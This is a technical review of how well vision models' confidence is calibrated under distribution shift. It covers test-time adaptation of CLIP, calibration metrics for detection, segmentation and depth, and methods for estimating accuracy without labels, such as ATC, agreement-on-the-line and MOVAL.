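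Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation*, found that calibration error rose steadily during adaptation with Tent on CIFAR-10 photographs with Gaussian noise, roughly tripling by the end. The type of noise never changed, so the increase came from the updates, not from harder images. A temperature fitted before deployment can't correct this, because the updates change the network it was fitted to.

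### Prompt tuning on a single picture

Engineers can adapt CLIP by tuning its prompt without changing its encoders. Test-time prompt tuning (TPT) does this separately for each image. It makes 63 altered views of the image, usually with AugMix, and keeps the views on which CLIP is most confident. It then averages CLIP's predictions for those views and adjusts the prompt's vectors to lower the entropy of that average. CLIP classifies the original image with the tuned prompt.

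TPT improved accuracy slightly but made calibration much worse when Choi and colleagues tested it on ten datasets, ranging from aircraft to food. Average accuracy rose from 63.4% to 64.6%, while average ECE rose from 0.047 to 0.117. On satellite images, accuracy rose by about one point, while ECE nearly tripled, from 0.074 to 0.215.

Methods that don't tune prompts have the same problem. On ImageNet and its four shifted variants, every method in Sheng and colleagues' calibration test raised CLIP's average ECE, from 0.061 to between 0.115 and 0.530. The method with the highest ECE had 46% accuracy, so its average confidence must have been close to 100%. The most accurate method gained 4 points of accuracy and had an ECE of 0.250. Adapting to single pictures also made unknown classes slightly harder to detect. The accuracy gains depended on the model too. Seven of the benchmark's eight single-picture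 methods were tested on SigLIP across ten specialised datasets, and only TPT improved SigLIP's average accuracy.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty*, showed that much of the damage from adaptation occurs on images whose predicted class stays the same. On ImageNet-A, TPT left the predicted class unchanged for 83% of images. Accuracy on these images could not change, but average confidence rose by 13 points. TPS, a method that shifts the text vectors, left the class unchanged for 66% of images and raised confidence on them by 30 points.

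### Keeping the accuracy without the overconfidence

For each picture, Jiang and colleagues' remedy compares the entropy of the adapted model's prediction with that of the original CLIP's prediction. If adaptation has lowered the entropy, the method raises the temperature just enough to restore the original value. Otherwise, it leaves the prediction unchanged. For example, with two classes, if CLIP gave 60% to dog and the adapted model gives 90% to wolf, the corrected prediction is 60% wolf.

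The table gives averages over the four shifted variants of ImageNet for CLIP with a Vision Transformer. TDA stores earlier images that CLIP classified confidently and compares new ones with them, DPE updates both text and image vectors, and DLAE adjusts the logits.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, entropy restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no adaptation | 57.2% | 0.050 | – | – |
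| TPT | 59.8% | 0.121 | 0.067 | 0.056 |
| TPS | 63.2% | 0.285 | 0.141 | 0.082 |
| TDA | 58.5% | 0.109 | 0.071 | 0.056 |
| DPE | 63.9% | 0.224 | 0.108 | 0.067 |
| DLAE | 64.1% | 0.215 | 0.103 | 0.067 |

Restoring the entropy removed most of the added error, and DLAE kept its 7-point accuracy gain. No corrected method was quite as well calibrated as CLIP without adaptation.

Choi and colleagues instead replaced the objective that causes the problem. They trained the prompt to bring the prediction on the original picture close to the average prediction over the altered views. If the views disagree, this average is spread out, so training does not push the prediction toward higher confidence. Before averaging, they also sharpened the predictions for views on which CLIP is confident and flattened the others. On the same ten datasets, this gave an accuracy of 65.7% and an ECE of 0.037, both better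 than the original CLIP's. Earlier fixes had kept the entropy objective and added a penalty, and the best of them reached an ECE of 0.045.

For networks that adapt continuously, Nam and colleagues replace the softmax confidence with an estimate from their method, SICL. It repeatedly makes random changes to the mean and standard deviation of each feature channel in the first layer, which alter the image's style, such as its colour and contrast, more than its content. SICL then counts how often the predicted class stays the same. If the class is unchanged in 16 of 20 variants, the confidence is 80%, which SICL then reduces to guard against collapsed networks. Across several adaptation methods, calibration error was 13 points lower on average than with conventional corrections.

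SICL assumes that style has no bearing on the label. That is reasonable for a photograph of a dog, but in a scan or a stained tissue sample, brightness and colour can be part of the diagnosis. SICL can also assign high confidence to a consistent error. If the network labelled a tractor as a dog in all 20 styles, that prediction would get a confidence near 100%.

The entropy remedy has a different weakness, since it can restore confidence that was poorly calibrated to begin with. On Caltech101, a dataset of everyday objects, the original CLIP was underconfident. DPE raised its confidence to roughly the right level and cut ECE from 0.051 to 0.017, but restoring the original entropy raised ECE to 0.054.

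## Object detection, segmentation and depth estimation

An image classifier gives each picture one label and one confidence. A driving system also has to locate things, so its networks draw boxes around objects (detection), label every pixel (segmentation) or estimate the distance to whatever each pixel shows (depth estimation). A single frame then produces hundreds or even two million confidences, most of them for easy cases such as sky and empty road.

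### Boxes and missed objects

A detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence. It can be wrong about what an object is or where it is, but most detectors give only one confidence per box. Researchers usually count a box as right if the class is correct and the intersection over union (IoU) with a labelled box is at least 0.5. IoU is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

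The detection calibration error (D-ECE), which *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) defined, replaces accuracy with precision, the share of boxes in a bin that match a real object:

$$\text{D-ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N} \left| \text{precision}_b - \text{conf}_b \right|$$

Binning the boxes by position and size can also show whether the detector is overconfident about, for example, small boxes near the edge of the image.

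D-ECE counts all matched boxes equally, however accurately they are placed. The localisation-aware version (LaECE) gives each matched box a quality score between 0 and 1. In *Query2Uncertainty*, that score is 1 for a perfectly placed box and falls to 0 when the centre is 2 metres off. Suppose ten boxes have a confidence of 0.8, and eight match real objects but are each half a metre off. D-ECE is zero because the confidence equals the fraction of boxes that match. Each match has a quality of 0.75, so the average quality over all ten boxes is 0.6 and LaECE is 0.2, the difference between confidence and average quality.

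Both scores depend on the rule for deciding whether a predicted box matches a true one. Moving a box sideways by 2 pixels gives an IoU of 0.96 if the box is 100 pixels wide, but 0.33 if it is 4 pixels wide. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026) detects people in infrared drone images, and therefore replaces IoU with another measure of distance between boxes.

Neither score counts missed objects, because an object without a box has no confidence. If a detector draws 60 boxes at 90% confidence and 54 of them match pedestrians, its D-ECE is zero, even if the scene contained 100 pedestrians. *A Theoretical and Practical Framework for Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Object Detection* (2023) therefore counts each missed object as a detection with zero confidence.

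For a car, the more useful number may be the probability that a patch of road is empty. Multiplying a segmentation network's road probabilities over the patch doesn't give it. With 1,000 pixels at 99.9% each, the product is only 37%, because multiplication treats the pixels as independent when neighbouring pixels are usually right or wrong together. Riedlinger, Maag and Gottschalk (2025), in *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space*, instead train a network to predict the density λ of object centres across the image. The probability that region A contains none is

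$$P(\text{no object centre in } A) = \exp\left(-\int_A \lambda(u)\, du\right)$$

On German street scenes, with patches of 1,000 pixels, the new method had a calibration error of 0.003, compared with 0.22 for a segmentation network of the same design. Emptiness scores derived from Faster R-CNN, a standard detector, had an error of 0.99. The new method's error rose to 0.08 when the patch also had to avoid overlapping any object's bounding box, a requirement closer to what a driver needs. The method was also less accurate than Faster R-CNN at finding objects, and the tests did not include a change of weather.

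### Weather, night and new cities

| Dataset | What changes |
|---|---|
| ACDC | Real fog, rain, snow and night |
| Foggy Cityscapes | Simulated fog on daytime street scenes |
| Dark Zurich | Night |
| nuScenes, split by city | Training in Boston, testing in Singapore |
| MultiCorrupt | Ten kinds of camera and LiDAR damage, at three severities |
| Fishyscapes, SegmentMeIfYouCan | Objects outside the known classes |

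LiDAR measures distance with laser pulses. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime pictures from BDD100K, an American driving dataset, and tested them on ACDC. They measured accuracy by mAP50, which summarises precision and the share of objects found across all confidence thresholds, with a match at an IoU of 0.5. It fell by at most 3% in fog, 16–24% in snow, 19–35% in rain and 50–63% at night. Four of the five detectors show the pattern:

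| Detector | mAP50, clear | mAP50, night | ECE, clear | ECE, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| YOLO11m | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.021 | 0.014 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| DETR | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.58 |

The night accuracy figures are rough because mAP50 averages the four classes equally, and the night images contain only 22 trucks and 57 buses. For cars alone, the drop at night was 22–34%. The camera and country also changed along with the weather.

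The YOLO detectors' calibration error fell at night, although they found far fewer objects. Mahin and colleagues interpreted the low values as a sign of reliable confidence, but they could also be an artifact of averaging. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that detectors produce many boxes with confidence near zero, and these can dominate the average. Suppose 950 of 1,000 boxes have 1% confidence and are right 1% of the time, while the other 50 have 90% confidence and are right 60% of the time. The calibration error is 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015, even though the boxes a car would act on are overconfident by 30 percentage points. The calibration error also excludes missed objects, and YOLOv8n found only 52% of the cars at night, down from 70% in clear weather.

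*Query2Uncertainty* avoids some of this by averaging the error over confidence thresholds from 0.05 to 0.60. It tests 3D detectors on ordinary nuScenes scenes and on scenes corrupted with MultiCorrupt. The camera-based detector's D-ECE rose from 8.6% on ordinary scenes to 13.0% on corrupted ones, and the LiDAR-based detector's rose from 15.5% to 22.5%. Isotonic regression fitted separately for each class cut the camera detector's error to 3.0% on ordinary scenes but only to 7.4% on corrupted ones. Adding a measure of how familiar each detected object's features were cut the error on corrupted scenes to 7.2%. This addition helped more in the move from Boston to Singapore, where the error fell from 5.1% to 3.6%.

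Ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout did badly in these tests, with errors slightly above the uncorrected detector's on ordinary scenes. Classifier outputs can simply be averaged class by class, but boxes from different networks must first be grouped by object. In crowded scenes, the grouping merged neighbouring traffic cones and barriers. An ensemble also needs a way to score objects that only some of its networks find. *Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations to Calibrate Object Detectors in Microscopy Imaging* (2026) divides the summed confidence by the number of networks, so a box that two of five networks find with 90% confidence gets 36%.

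Changing how a detector is trained doesn't reliably improve its calibration either. *Improving Single Domain-Generalized Object Detection* (2024) found that more varied training images improved detection under shift but worsened detection expected calibration error (D-ECE) on both familiar and shifted images. According to *Correctness Metric Matters*, a fairer evaluation by Kuzucu and colleagues showed that plain isotonic regression achieved a D-ECE more than 7 points lower than Cal-DETR, a method that calibrates during training.

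Open-vocabulary detectors, which match image regions to written names, can in principle find types of objects that had no bounding boxes in their training data. But *Towards Domain-Generalized Open-Vocabulary Object Detection* (2026) reports that visual changes such as frost weaken the match between regions and names by amounts that vary from image to image.

### A label for every pixel

Per-pixel ECE treats each pixel as one prediction. In a Cityscapes image of 1,024 by 2,048 pixels, a distant pedestrian might cover 400 pixels. If the network labels all of them "road" with 99% confidence, the image's ECE changes by at most 0.0002. Errors also concentrate at the edges of objects, and *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (Kirscher, Kahl and colleagues, 2026) describes miscalibration as especially common there. An evaluation should therefore report ECE separately for boundaries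 and for small or rare classes.

Kirscher and colleagues also show that a correction fitted pixel by pixel can go wrong because some calibrators depend on the overall level of the logits, which the softmax ignores. For example, a calibrator that multiplies the first logit by 1 and the second by 2 turns logits of 2 and 1 into 2 and 2, or 50% each. It turns logits of 3 and 2, which originally gave the same prediction as 2 and 1, into 3 and 4, or 27% and 73%. In segmentation, the level varies across the image, so the correction varies with it. Removing the level first improved calibration in most of their comparisons, including on corrupted images.

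The example also changes the predicted class, which can move the outline of a tumour in a brain scan. Kirscher and colleagues built calibrators that leave every predicted label unchanged, as temperature scaling does, but are more flexible. These retained most of the gain in calibration.

Night is the hardest condition for segmentation as well. *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) fine-tuned a large pretrained network on ACDC's clear images and measured mean IoU, the overlap between predicted and true regions averaged over classes. Mean IoU was 83% in fog, 79% in rain, 77% in snow and 58% at night. Training on all conditions raised the night figure only to 62%, so a lack of night training images does not explain most of the gap. Darkness removes information, and *CoPT* (2025) adds that lamps light some parts of an object and hide others, whereas fog changes the object's appearance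 more evenly. *LiDSeg* (November 2026), a network designed for bad weather and trained on all four conditions, reached only 55–56% at night. In *Heuristic Self-Paced Learning for Domain Adaptive Semantic Segmentation under Adverse Conditions* (2026), the best adaptation without ACDC labels reached 72.9% over the whole dataset.

In *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026), uncertainty estimates degraded less than the segmentation itself. Heavy noise, blur and lower resolution cut the Dice score, a measure of overlap, from 0.76 to 0.19, while the AUROC for using uncertainty to separate wrong pixels from right ones fell from 0.77 to 0.66. Even so, deferring the most uncertain pixels helped little because so many of the rest were also wrong.

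### Networks that predict their own error

For a distance there is no list of classes to spread probability over. Instead, the network can output an estimate μ and a standard deviation σ for each pixel, and engineers train both with the Gaussian likelihood loss, where y is the true distance:

$$L = \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \log \sigma$$

The first term penalizes a σ that is too small for the error, and the second penalizes one that is too large. For pixels with a typical error of 2 metres, the average loss is 2.0 at σ = 1, 1.19 at σ = 2 and 1.51 at σ = 4, so it is lowest when σ matches the error. 3D detectors use the same loss for the position and size of a box. The loss does not constrain σ on images unlike the training set.

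Interval coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true distance, tests whether σ is the right size. If the errors are Gaussian, the interval μ ± 1.645σ should contain the true distance 90% of the time. If σ is half as large as it should be, coverage falls to 59%. The miscalibration area is the average gap between expected and actual coverage over all expected levels from 0 to 100%.

Many studies of depth estimation measure only whether larger predicted uncertainties go with larger errors. This doesn't show whether the uncertainties are the right size, since halving every σ leaves the ranking unchanged. Kim and Huang (2026), in *Calibrating the Uncertainty of Self-Supervised Monocular Depth without Labels*, point out that this limitation applies to the tests of Depth Anything V2 by Landgraf and colleagues. The good results in those tests show that the uncertainty ranks errors well,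 but not that errors are typically about 1 metre when the predicted σ is 1 metre.

### The audit of 3D reconstruction

In August 2026, Deng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models*, checked the size of the uncertainty in seven models on 13 datasets. These models turn a few photographs into a 3D point for every pixel, along with a confidence C. Training uses C to weight each pixel's error e:

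$$L = \sum_i \left( C_i e_i - \alpha \log C_i \right)$$

For a group of pixels with the same confidence C, the loss is lowest when C equals the constant α divided by their mean error. So α/C should equal the expected error, and the audit compares it with the actual error.

Within an image, predicted error tracked the ranking of real error consistently but only moderately, with a median rank correlation of 0.43 and values above 0.1 in 166 of 168 combinations of model, dataset and output. The size of the predicted error was wrong by a median factor of 2.4, mostly because it was too small. Intervals meant to cover 90% of errors covered a median of 57%. The models underestimated error most at the pixels where they were most confident. For MASt3R, one of the seven models, the real error was about twice the predicted error in the least confident group of pixels and 15 times the predicted error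 in the most confident group.

Deng and colleagues trained a new confidence layer for DUSt3R, another of the models, until it was calibrated on its training frames. It was still overconfident on held-out frames, so longer training would not have solved the problem. Its confidence matched the size of errors only under training conditions. A change in the scenes, in how the model scales its output or in the reference used for comparison was enough to make it miscalibrated.

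Their correction replaces the predicted error σ̂ with

$$\hat{\sigma}' = e^{c}\, \hat{\sigma}^{\,b}$$

If pixels with predicted errors of 1 and 16 centimetres actually have errors of 4 and 16, setting e^c to 4 and b to 0.5 corrects both predictions. Any positive b keeps the pixels in the same order by predicted error. Using constants from the other 12 datasets reduced the median factor from 2.4 to 1.35. Refitting the constants on a few labelled scenes from the target dataset reduced it to between 1.06 and 1.18, depending on the model, with a median of 1.12.

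After refitting, the 90% intervals covered about 90% of errors over a whole dataset, but coverage was within 5 points of 90% in only a third of held-out scenes. Two scenes can have the same confidence but different errors. If the model predicts an error of 5 centimetres in both and the real errors are 3 and 7, no function of the confidence can correct both. Fitting a separate multiplier for each scene on that scene's own labels brought coverage within 5 points in 87% of scenes. The remaining scenes differed in the distribution of their errors, for example in how many were very large. Giving more weight to calibration frames with similar confidences did not help, because those frames did not have similar errors.

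Other designs produced uncertainty estimates that were too small or too large. Marigold estimates uncertainty from the disagreement among ten sampled predictions, and its 90% intervals covered only 17–41% of pixels. UniDepth v2 predicts its error directly, and the predicted error was 3 to 34 times too large.

### More frames and more sensors

A second camera can help correct a depth network's uncertainty estimates without labels. Kim and Huang tested networks that estimate depth from one image. On KITTI, a German driving dataset, the real errors were between 0.6 and 6 times the predicted ones. To correct the predictions, they computed a second depth map by matching the left and right images of a stereo pair, then set one constant using the median difference between the two depth maps. The car needs the stereo pair only for this step. For 16 of 17 uncertainty estimates, the constant was within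 8% of the one fitted on LiDAR measurements.

The constant has to be measured again in each new setting. On nuScenes, which has no stereo pairs, the KITTI constant left errors 1.4 times too large for one network. On two other datasets, the stereo method agreed less well with LiDAR, probably because stereo matching produced more errors there.

Combining sensor measurements also requires an accurate σ for each sensor, because the usual method weights each measurement by 1/σ². If a camera and a radar both report a σ of 0.5 metres but the camera's true σ is 1.2 metres, the system gives them equal weight when the camera should get about 15%.

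Extra frames add less than they seem to. If n measurements each have standard deviation σ and every pair has correlation ρ, their average has standard deviation

$$\sigma_{\text{avg}} = \sigma \sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

Averaging estimates from 25 frames, each with an error of 1 metre, reduces the error to 0.2 metres if the errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average has an error of 0.72 metres, and adding more frames cannot reduce it below about 0.71 metres. High correlation is likely in consecutive frames because they share a camera, a network and conditions such as fog. Deng and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Correia Marques and colleagues, which found that 3D maps built from many frames were overconfident, partly because the method assumed the frames were independent.

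Different sensors should share fewer errors, but bad weather can affect camera and LiDAR together. Different networks also share errors. Kim and Huang trained the uncertainty estimate σ to predict where a network's depth disagrees with that of a second network of another design. This corrected much of the error that a single constant cannot correct, but the two networks still agreed with each other more than either agreed with LiDAR.

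## Estimating accuracy on shifted data without labels

A hospital that installs a new scanner may collect thousands of images before the first biopsy results arrive. Its classifier may be less accurate on these images than on those from the old scanner. Several methods try to estimate accuracy on the new images using only what the hospital has at that point: the classifier, the new images, and labelled validation images from the old scanner.

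### Estimates from confidence

The simplest estimate of a classifier's accuracy on new, unlabeled images is its average confidence on them. If its average confidence is 81%, for example, its estimated accuracy is also 81%. The error in this estimate is the average confidence minus the true accuracy on those images, so the estimate is too high whenever the shift leaves the model overconfident.

The difference of confidences method estimates accuracy on new images by subtracting the fall in average confidence from the validation accuracy. If validation accuracy is 80% and average confidence falls from 88% on the validation images to 81% on the new ones, the estimate is 80 − (88 − 81) = 73%. The method assumes that the model is equally overconfident on both sets, so the estimate is too high if overconfidence grows under shift, as it often does.

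Average thresholded confidence (ATC), which Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, introduced, counts images instead of averaging their confidences:

1. Measure the accuracy on validation images, here 80%.
2. Find the confidence threshold that 20% of the validation images fall below.
3. Count how many new images fall below the same threshold. If 35% do, the estimated accuracy is 65%.

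The estimate is correct as long as the number of wrong answers above the threshold equals the number of right answers below it, so the images below the threshold don't have to be the ones the model gets wrong.

*On Orderings of Probability Vectors and Unsupervised Performance Estimation* (Maaz, Qiao and colleagues, 2023) points out that ATC uses only the order of the scores. With two classes, confidence and entropy rank images identically, so they give the same estimate. With three classes they can differ. For example, predictions of 50%, 50%, 0% and 50%, 30%, 20% have the same confidence, but the second has higher entropy.

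A fourth method estimates accuracy by training a second network from a different random initialization and measuring how often the two networks agree on the new images. On familiar images, this agreement rate roughly equals the accuracy, according to *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024).

Garg and colleagues compared these methods after temperature scaling on familiar images. The table gives the average error, in percentage points, of the estimated accuracy for a DenseNet-121. The ATC results are for the version that uses entropy.

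| Shift | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Agreement of two networks | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 11.9 | 11.1 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Living17, familiar subtypes | 10.5 | 10.1 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living17, unseen subtypes | 26.1 | 25.7 | 23.5 | 11.4 |

ATC had the lowest error on all five, but it was still 11 points off when the test images showed unseen subtypes of the known classes, and 18 points off on a similar dataset of man-made objects. Using labelled, shifted images of familiar subtypes to correct the difference of confidences reduced that method's error on unseen Living17 subtypes from 24 points to 13, which was still worse than ATC's 10 in that test.

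Garg and colleagues also analysed a simple two-class problem. The classifier relies on one feature that always indicates the class, such as an animal's shape, and another that only tends to accompany the class, such as snow behind wolves. ATC estimates accuracy exactly if only the link between snow and wolves changes. It overestimates accuracy if the range of the reliable feature also narrows, making the animals' shapes less distinct.

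### Agreement-on-the-line

Accuracy on shifted images often follows accuracy on familiar ones along a line, but fitting that line takes labels from the shifted set. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way around this. They measured how often pairs of networks gave the same answer, first on familiar images and then on shifted ones. Where the accuracies fell on a line, the agreements fell on almost the same line:

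$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{agreement}_{\text{shifted}}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{agreement}_{\text{familiar}}) + b$$

Measuring agreement between networks requires no labels, so engineers can fit the slope a and intercept b to agreement rates and then use the same line to predict accuracy. Suppose one pair of networks agrees on 92% of familiar images and 80.6% of shifted ones, and another pair agrees on 86% and 71.6%. On the probit scale, the line through these two points has a = 0.9 and b = −0.4. A network with 85% accuracy on familiar images should therefore get about 70% on the shifted ones.

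A more accurate version also uses how often each network agrees with the others on the new images. Each pair of networks gives one equation for the sum of their two unknown accuracies (on the probit scale), so the method needs at least three networks to solve for all of them. Saved copies from different stages of one training run can replace separately trained networks. The accuracy estimates were then off by an average of 2.2 points on new photographs of CIFAR-10 classes and 3.6 on ImageNet-V2.

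When the agreements don't fall on a line, the accuracies usually don't either, so users can tell without labels when the method is likely to be unreliable. On ImageNet-V2, the agreement line explained 99% of the variation between pairs, and the method's average error was 2.1 points, compared with 1.1 for ATC. On Camelyon17's tissue from a new hospital, the line explained only 23% of the variation, and the error rose to 5.5 points. ATC's error there was 11.9 points, and users could not have detected the problem from its output.

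The lines seem to match only for neural networks. For random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers, Baek and colleagues found that the agreement line had a different slope or intercept from the accuracy line. Agreement and accuracy can also diverge for neural networks. The 2024 survey describes an experiment that re-sorted images by how much blue they contained to change the balance between rare and common features, which in theory makes agreement and accuracy diverge.

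Accuracy is harder to estimate for fine-tuned foundation models because copies of the same pretrained network tend to make the same mistakes. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) trained new final layers on a frozen CLIP model. When the copies differed only in the order or selection of their training images, they agreed almost as often on shifted images as on familiar ones, which would suggest that accuracy had barely fallen. Starting each final layer from different random weights brought the trend in agreement between familiar and shifted images into line with the trend in accuracy. On corrupted CIFAR-10, this cut the average relative error of the accuracy estimates from about 36% to 15%, which is still large.

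Some methods produce only a score that is correlated with accuracy. In *Leveraging Gradients for Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation under Distribution Shift*, Xie, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) treat the network's confident predictions as correct labels, give the other images random labels, and measure how strongly the resulting loss would change the last layer. A larger change suggests lower accuracy. An engineer could use this score to rank ten new hospitals by expected accuracy, but would need labelled data from some of them to convert the scores into accuracies.

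### Why no estimator works for every shift

Suppose a classifier sorts biopsy images into low-grade and high-grade cancer, and a hospital sends it 100 new images. Twenty are borderline, and the classifier calls all of them low-grade. If the hospital's pathologists follow the criteria used in training, borderline cases are low-grade and the classifier gets 90 images right. If they follow revised criteria that count borderline cases as high-grade, it gets 70 right.

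The images, the confidences and the agreement between networks are the same in both cases, so any method that doesn't use labels must give the same estimate in both. That estimate is at least 10 points off in one of them, and more unlabelled images would not help. The warning sign for agreement-on-the-line also fails, because changing the criteria doesn't change how often networks agree.

Garg and colleagues prove that one can determine the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if assumptions about the shift leave a single possible labelling rule for the new images. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proves a counterpart for prediction sets. The same unlabelled images can fit two labelling rules that need different thresholds, so a method that covers every class under both rules must return unnecessarily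 large sets under one of them. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that, without new labels, one generally can't estimate how well any single classifier could fit both the old and new labels.

Assuming either covariate shift or label shift is enough to estimate accuracy without labels, provided the training data include every kind of image met in use. But the two assumptions can give different estimates for the same images. Suppose a classifier predicts disease whenever it sees a certain shadow. In the validation data, half the patients have the disease, and the shadow appears in 90% of them and in 30% of healthy patients, so the classifier is right 80% of the time. The shadow appears in 60% of the validation images but only 36% of the images at a new clinic.

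- Under label shift, the shadow is as common as before among sick patients and among healthy ones. The new rate then implies that 10% of patients have the disease, and accuracy is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 72%.
- Under covariate shift, an image with the shadow still means a 75% chance of disease, and an image without it an 87.5% chance of health. Accuracy is 0.36 × 0.75 + 0.64 × 0.875 = 83%.

So accuracy has either fallen by 8 points or risen by 3, and the images alone can't show which.

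This ambiguity also arises in practice. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, studied a model that uses tables of customer data to predict who will cancel a music subscription. Recorded activity can drop because customers listen less or because a software fault replaces some of their counts with zeros. An estimator that assumed customers had changed misestimated the model's F1 score (a measure combining precision and recall) by 0.01 when they had, but by 0.16 when the software had failed. An estimator that assumed a software fault was off by 0.41 when customers had changed and by 0.05 when the software had failed. Similarly, when images from a vehicle's camera get darker, the cause could be more night driving or a dirty lens.

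### A separate correction for each class

Most of these estimators treat all classes alike, which makes their estimates unreliable when some classes are rare. Suppose a skin-lesion classifier is right 95% of the time when it predicts "benign" and 60% of the time when it predicts "melanoma". In the validation data, 90% of its predictions are benign, so its accuracy is 91.5%. At a specialist clinic, half its predictions are melanoma. If each kind of prediction is as reliable as before, accuracy falls to 77.5%. But if the network is equally confident in both kinds, ATC with one threshold still estimates 91.5%. Separate thresholds for benign and melanoma predictions would give the correct estimate of 77.5%.

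*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas et al., 2026) presents MOVAL, a tool that fits such a correction for each predicted class. MOVAL applies the correction to temperature scaling, the difference of confidences and ATC, also replaces confidence with other scores such as entropy and energy, and then averages several of the resulting estimates. Because the correction is separate for each class, MOVAL can estimate sensitivity, precision and F1 score as well as accuracy.

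MOVAL's evaluation covered six tasks and 6,572 test settings. Three were classification tasks, on skin lesions and on versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with some classes made rare. The other three involved outlining the heart, the prostate and brain lesions on MRI scans. The shifts combined simulated damage with real changes of scanner or hospital.

On seven skin-lesion datasets from other institutions, the average error in estimated accuracy was 3.9 points, 43% lower than the 6.9 points for ATC after temperature scaling. Most of the gain came from class-specific thresholds, which alone reduced the error to 4.7 points, and the rest came from averaging. In segmentation, the error in estimated F1 score was slightly less than half that of the best existing method, at 3.4 versus 7.1 points on two-dimensional slices and 7.7 versus 16.1 on three-dimensional scans.

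The baselines were uncorrected confidence, temperature scaling, the difference of confidences, and ATC with and without temperature scaling. Li and colleagues leave agreement-on-the-line for future work, so these results don't show whether it is better than their method. They also chose a different combination of estimates for each task and measure. If test results guided that choice, an operator at a new site should expect a smaller gain.

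For classifiers, accuracy was easier to estimate than F1 score or precision. MOVAL's estimates were off by an average of 15 points for F1 score and 24 points for precision. The precision error is too large for a clinic to judge whether false alarms have become too common.

MOVAL is meant for changes in how images are taken, such as a new scanner or protocol. It assumes that the labelling criteria stay the same and that the new patients resemble the old ones in region, demographics and patterns of disease. It tolerates some change in class frequencies, but works best when the frequencies match. The experiments used ResNets and U-Nets, so they don't show how well MOVAL works on large pretrained models.

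### Tests that only detect a change

Input-drift tests check only whether the new images differ from the old ones, which is easier than estimating accuracy. Some compute a distance between the features of the old images and those of the new ones. Others train a second classifier to tell old images from new ones, and report drift if it does better than chance.

Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, applied PathGen-CLIP, a version of CLIP trained on tissue images, to the tumour task in Camelyon17. Three hospitals with the same type of scanner served as the reference, and two hospitals with other scanners served as the new sites. On two common distance measures, both new sites differed from the reference about 25 times as much as random batches of reference images did.

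At the first new site, the chance that the model scored a tumour patch above a normal one fell by about 0.25. At the second, it rose slightly, by 0.03 to 0.06, even though that site was twice as far from the reference as the first site on a third distance measure. An alarm based on drift would have flagged both hospitals, with a stronger warning at the second, where the model worked better.

A drift test can also stay silent when accuracy falls, as it would if only the pathologists' grading criteria changed.

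Guan and Zhou propose monitoring confidence as well, because it fell at the first site and rose at the second. Two sites are little evidence for a general rule, and the 20 batches drawn from each are not independent tests. Their main indicator, a rescaled average confidence, fell by 0.05 to 0.06 at the first site, which means that average confidence fell by only about 3 percentage points. The difference of confidences would therefore have estimated an accuracy loss of about 3 points, probably far too little given how much worse the model had become at separating tumours from normal tissue.

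### What a small labelled sample adds

Labeling a random sample of images from the new setting makes it possible to estimate accuracy without assumptions about the shift. If a hospital labels 100 new images chosen at random and the classifier gets 65 right, its estimated accuracy is 65%, plus or minus about 9 points at 95% confidence. With 400 labels, the margin is about 5 points.

An accuracy estimate from 100 labelled images is off by just under 4 points on average, about the same as MOVAL's error on the outside skin-lesion datasets. But the labelled estimate remains equally good when grading criteria change or unseen subtypes appear, where methods without labels can be far off. The labelled images must be a random sample, not just those the classifier flagged.

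The hospital can use the same labels to test a label-free estimator such as ATC. If ATC estimates 80% accuracy but accuracy on the 100 labeled images is 65%, ATC's assumption has probably failed at this site. If the two figures agree, the hospital has some reason to use ATC until it labels the next sample. Li and colleagues recommend labeling such a sample whenever the shift may have changed how confidence relates to correctness, to check the estimate and refit the correction.

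Checking every class takes many more labels than checking overall accuracy. Han and colleagues calculate how many are needed to set useful prediction-set thresholds for all classes at once. For 90% coverage in each of ten classes, with 95% confidence that all ten meet the target, their procedure needs at least 57 labelled images per class before it can exclude any class from a prediction set. With 1,000 classes, it needs 101 per class. Halving the error in the thresholds takes about four times as many labels. Rare classes increase the total further when images are sampled at random. If one image in 1,000 shows a particular disease, a hospital would have to label about 57,000 images to find 57 examples.

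## Using uncertainty in deployed systems

A deployed system chooses an action by comparing the confidence of each prediction with a threshold. If the confidence is above the threshold, the system acts on the prediction on its own. Otherwise, hospital software passes the case to a person, and a car warns its driver, slows down or stops. The right threshold depends on how bad each outcome would be.

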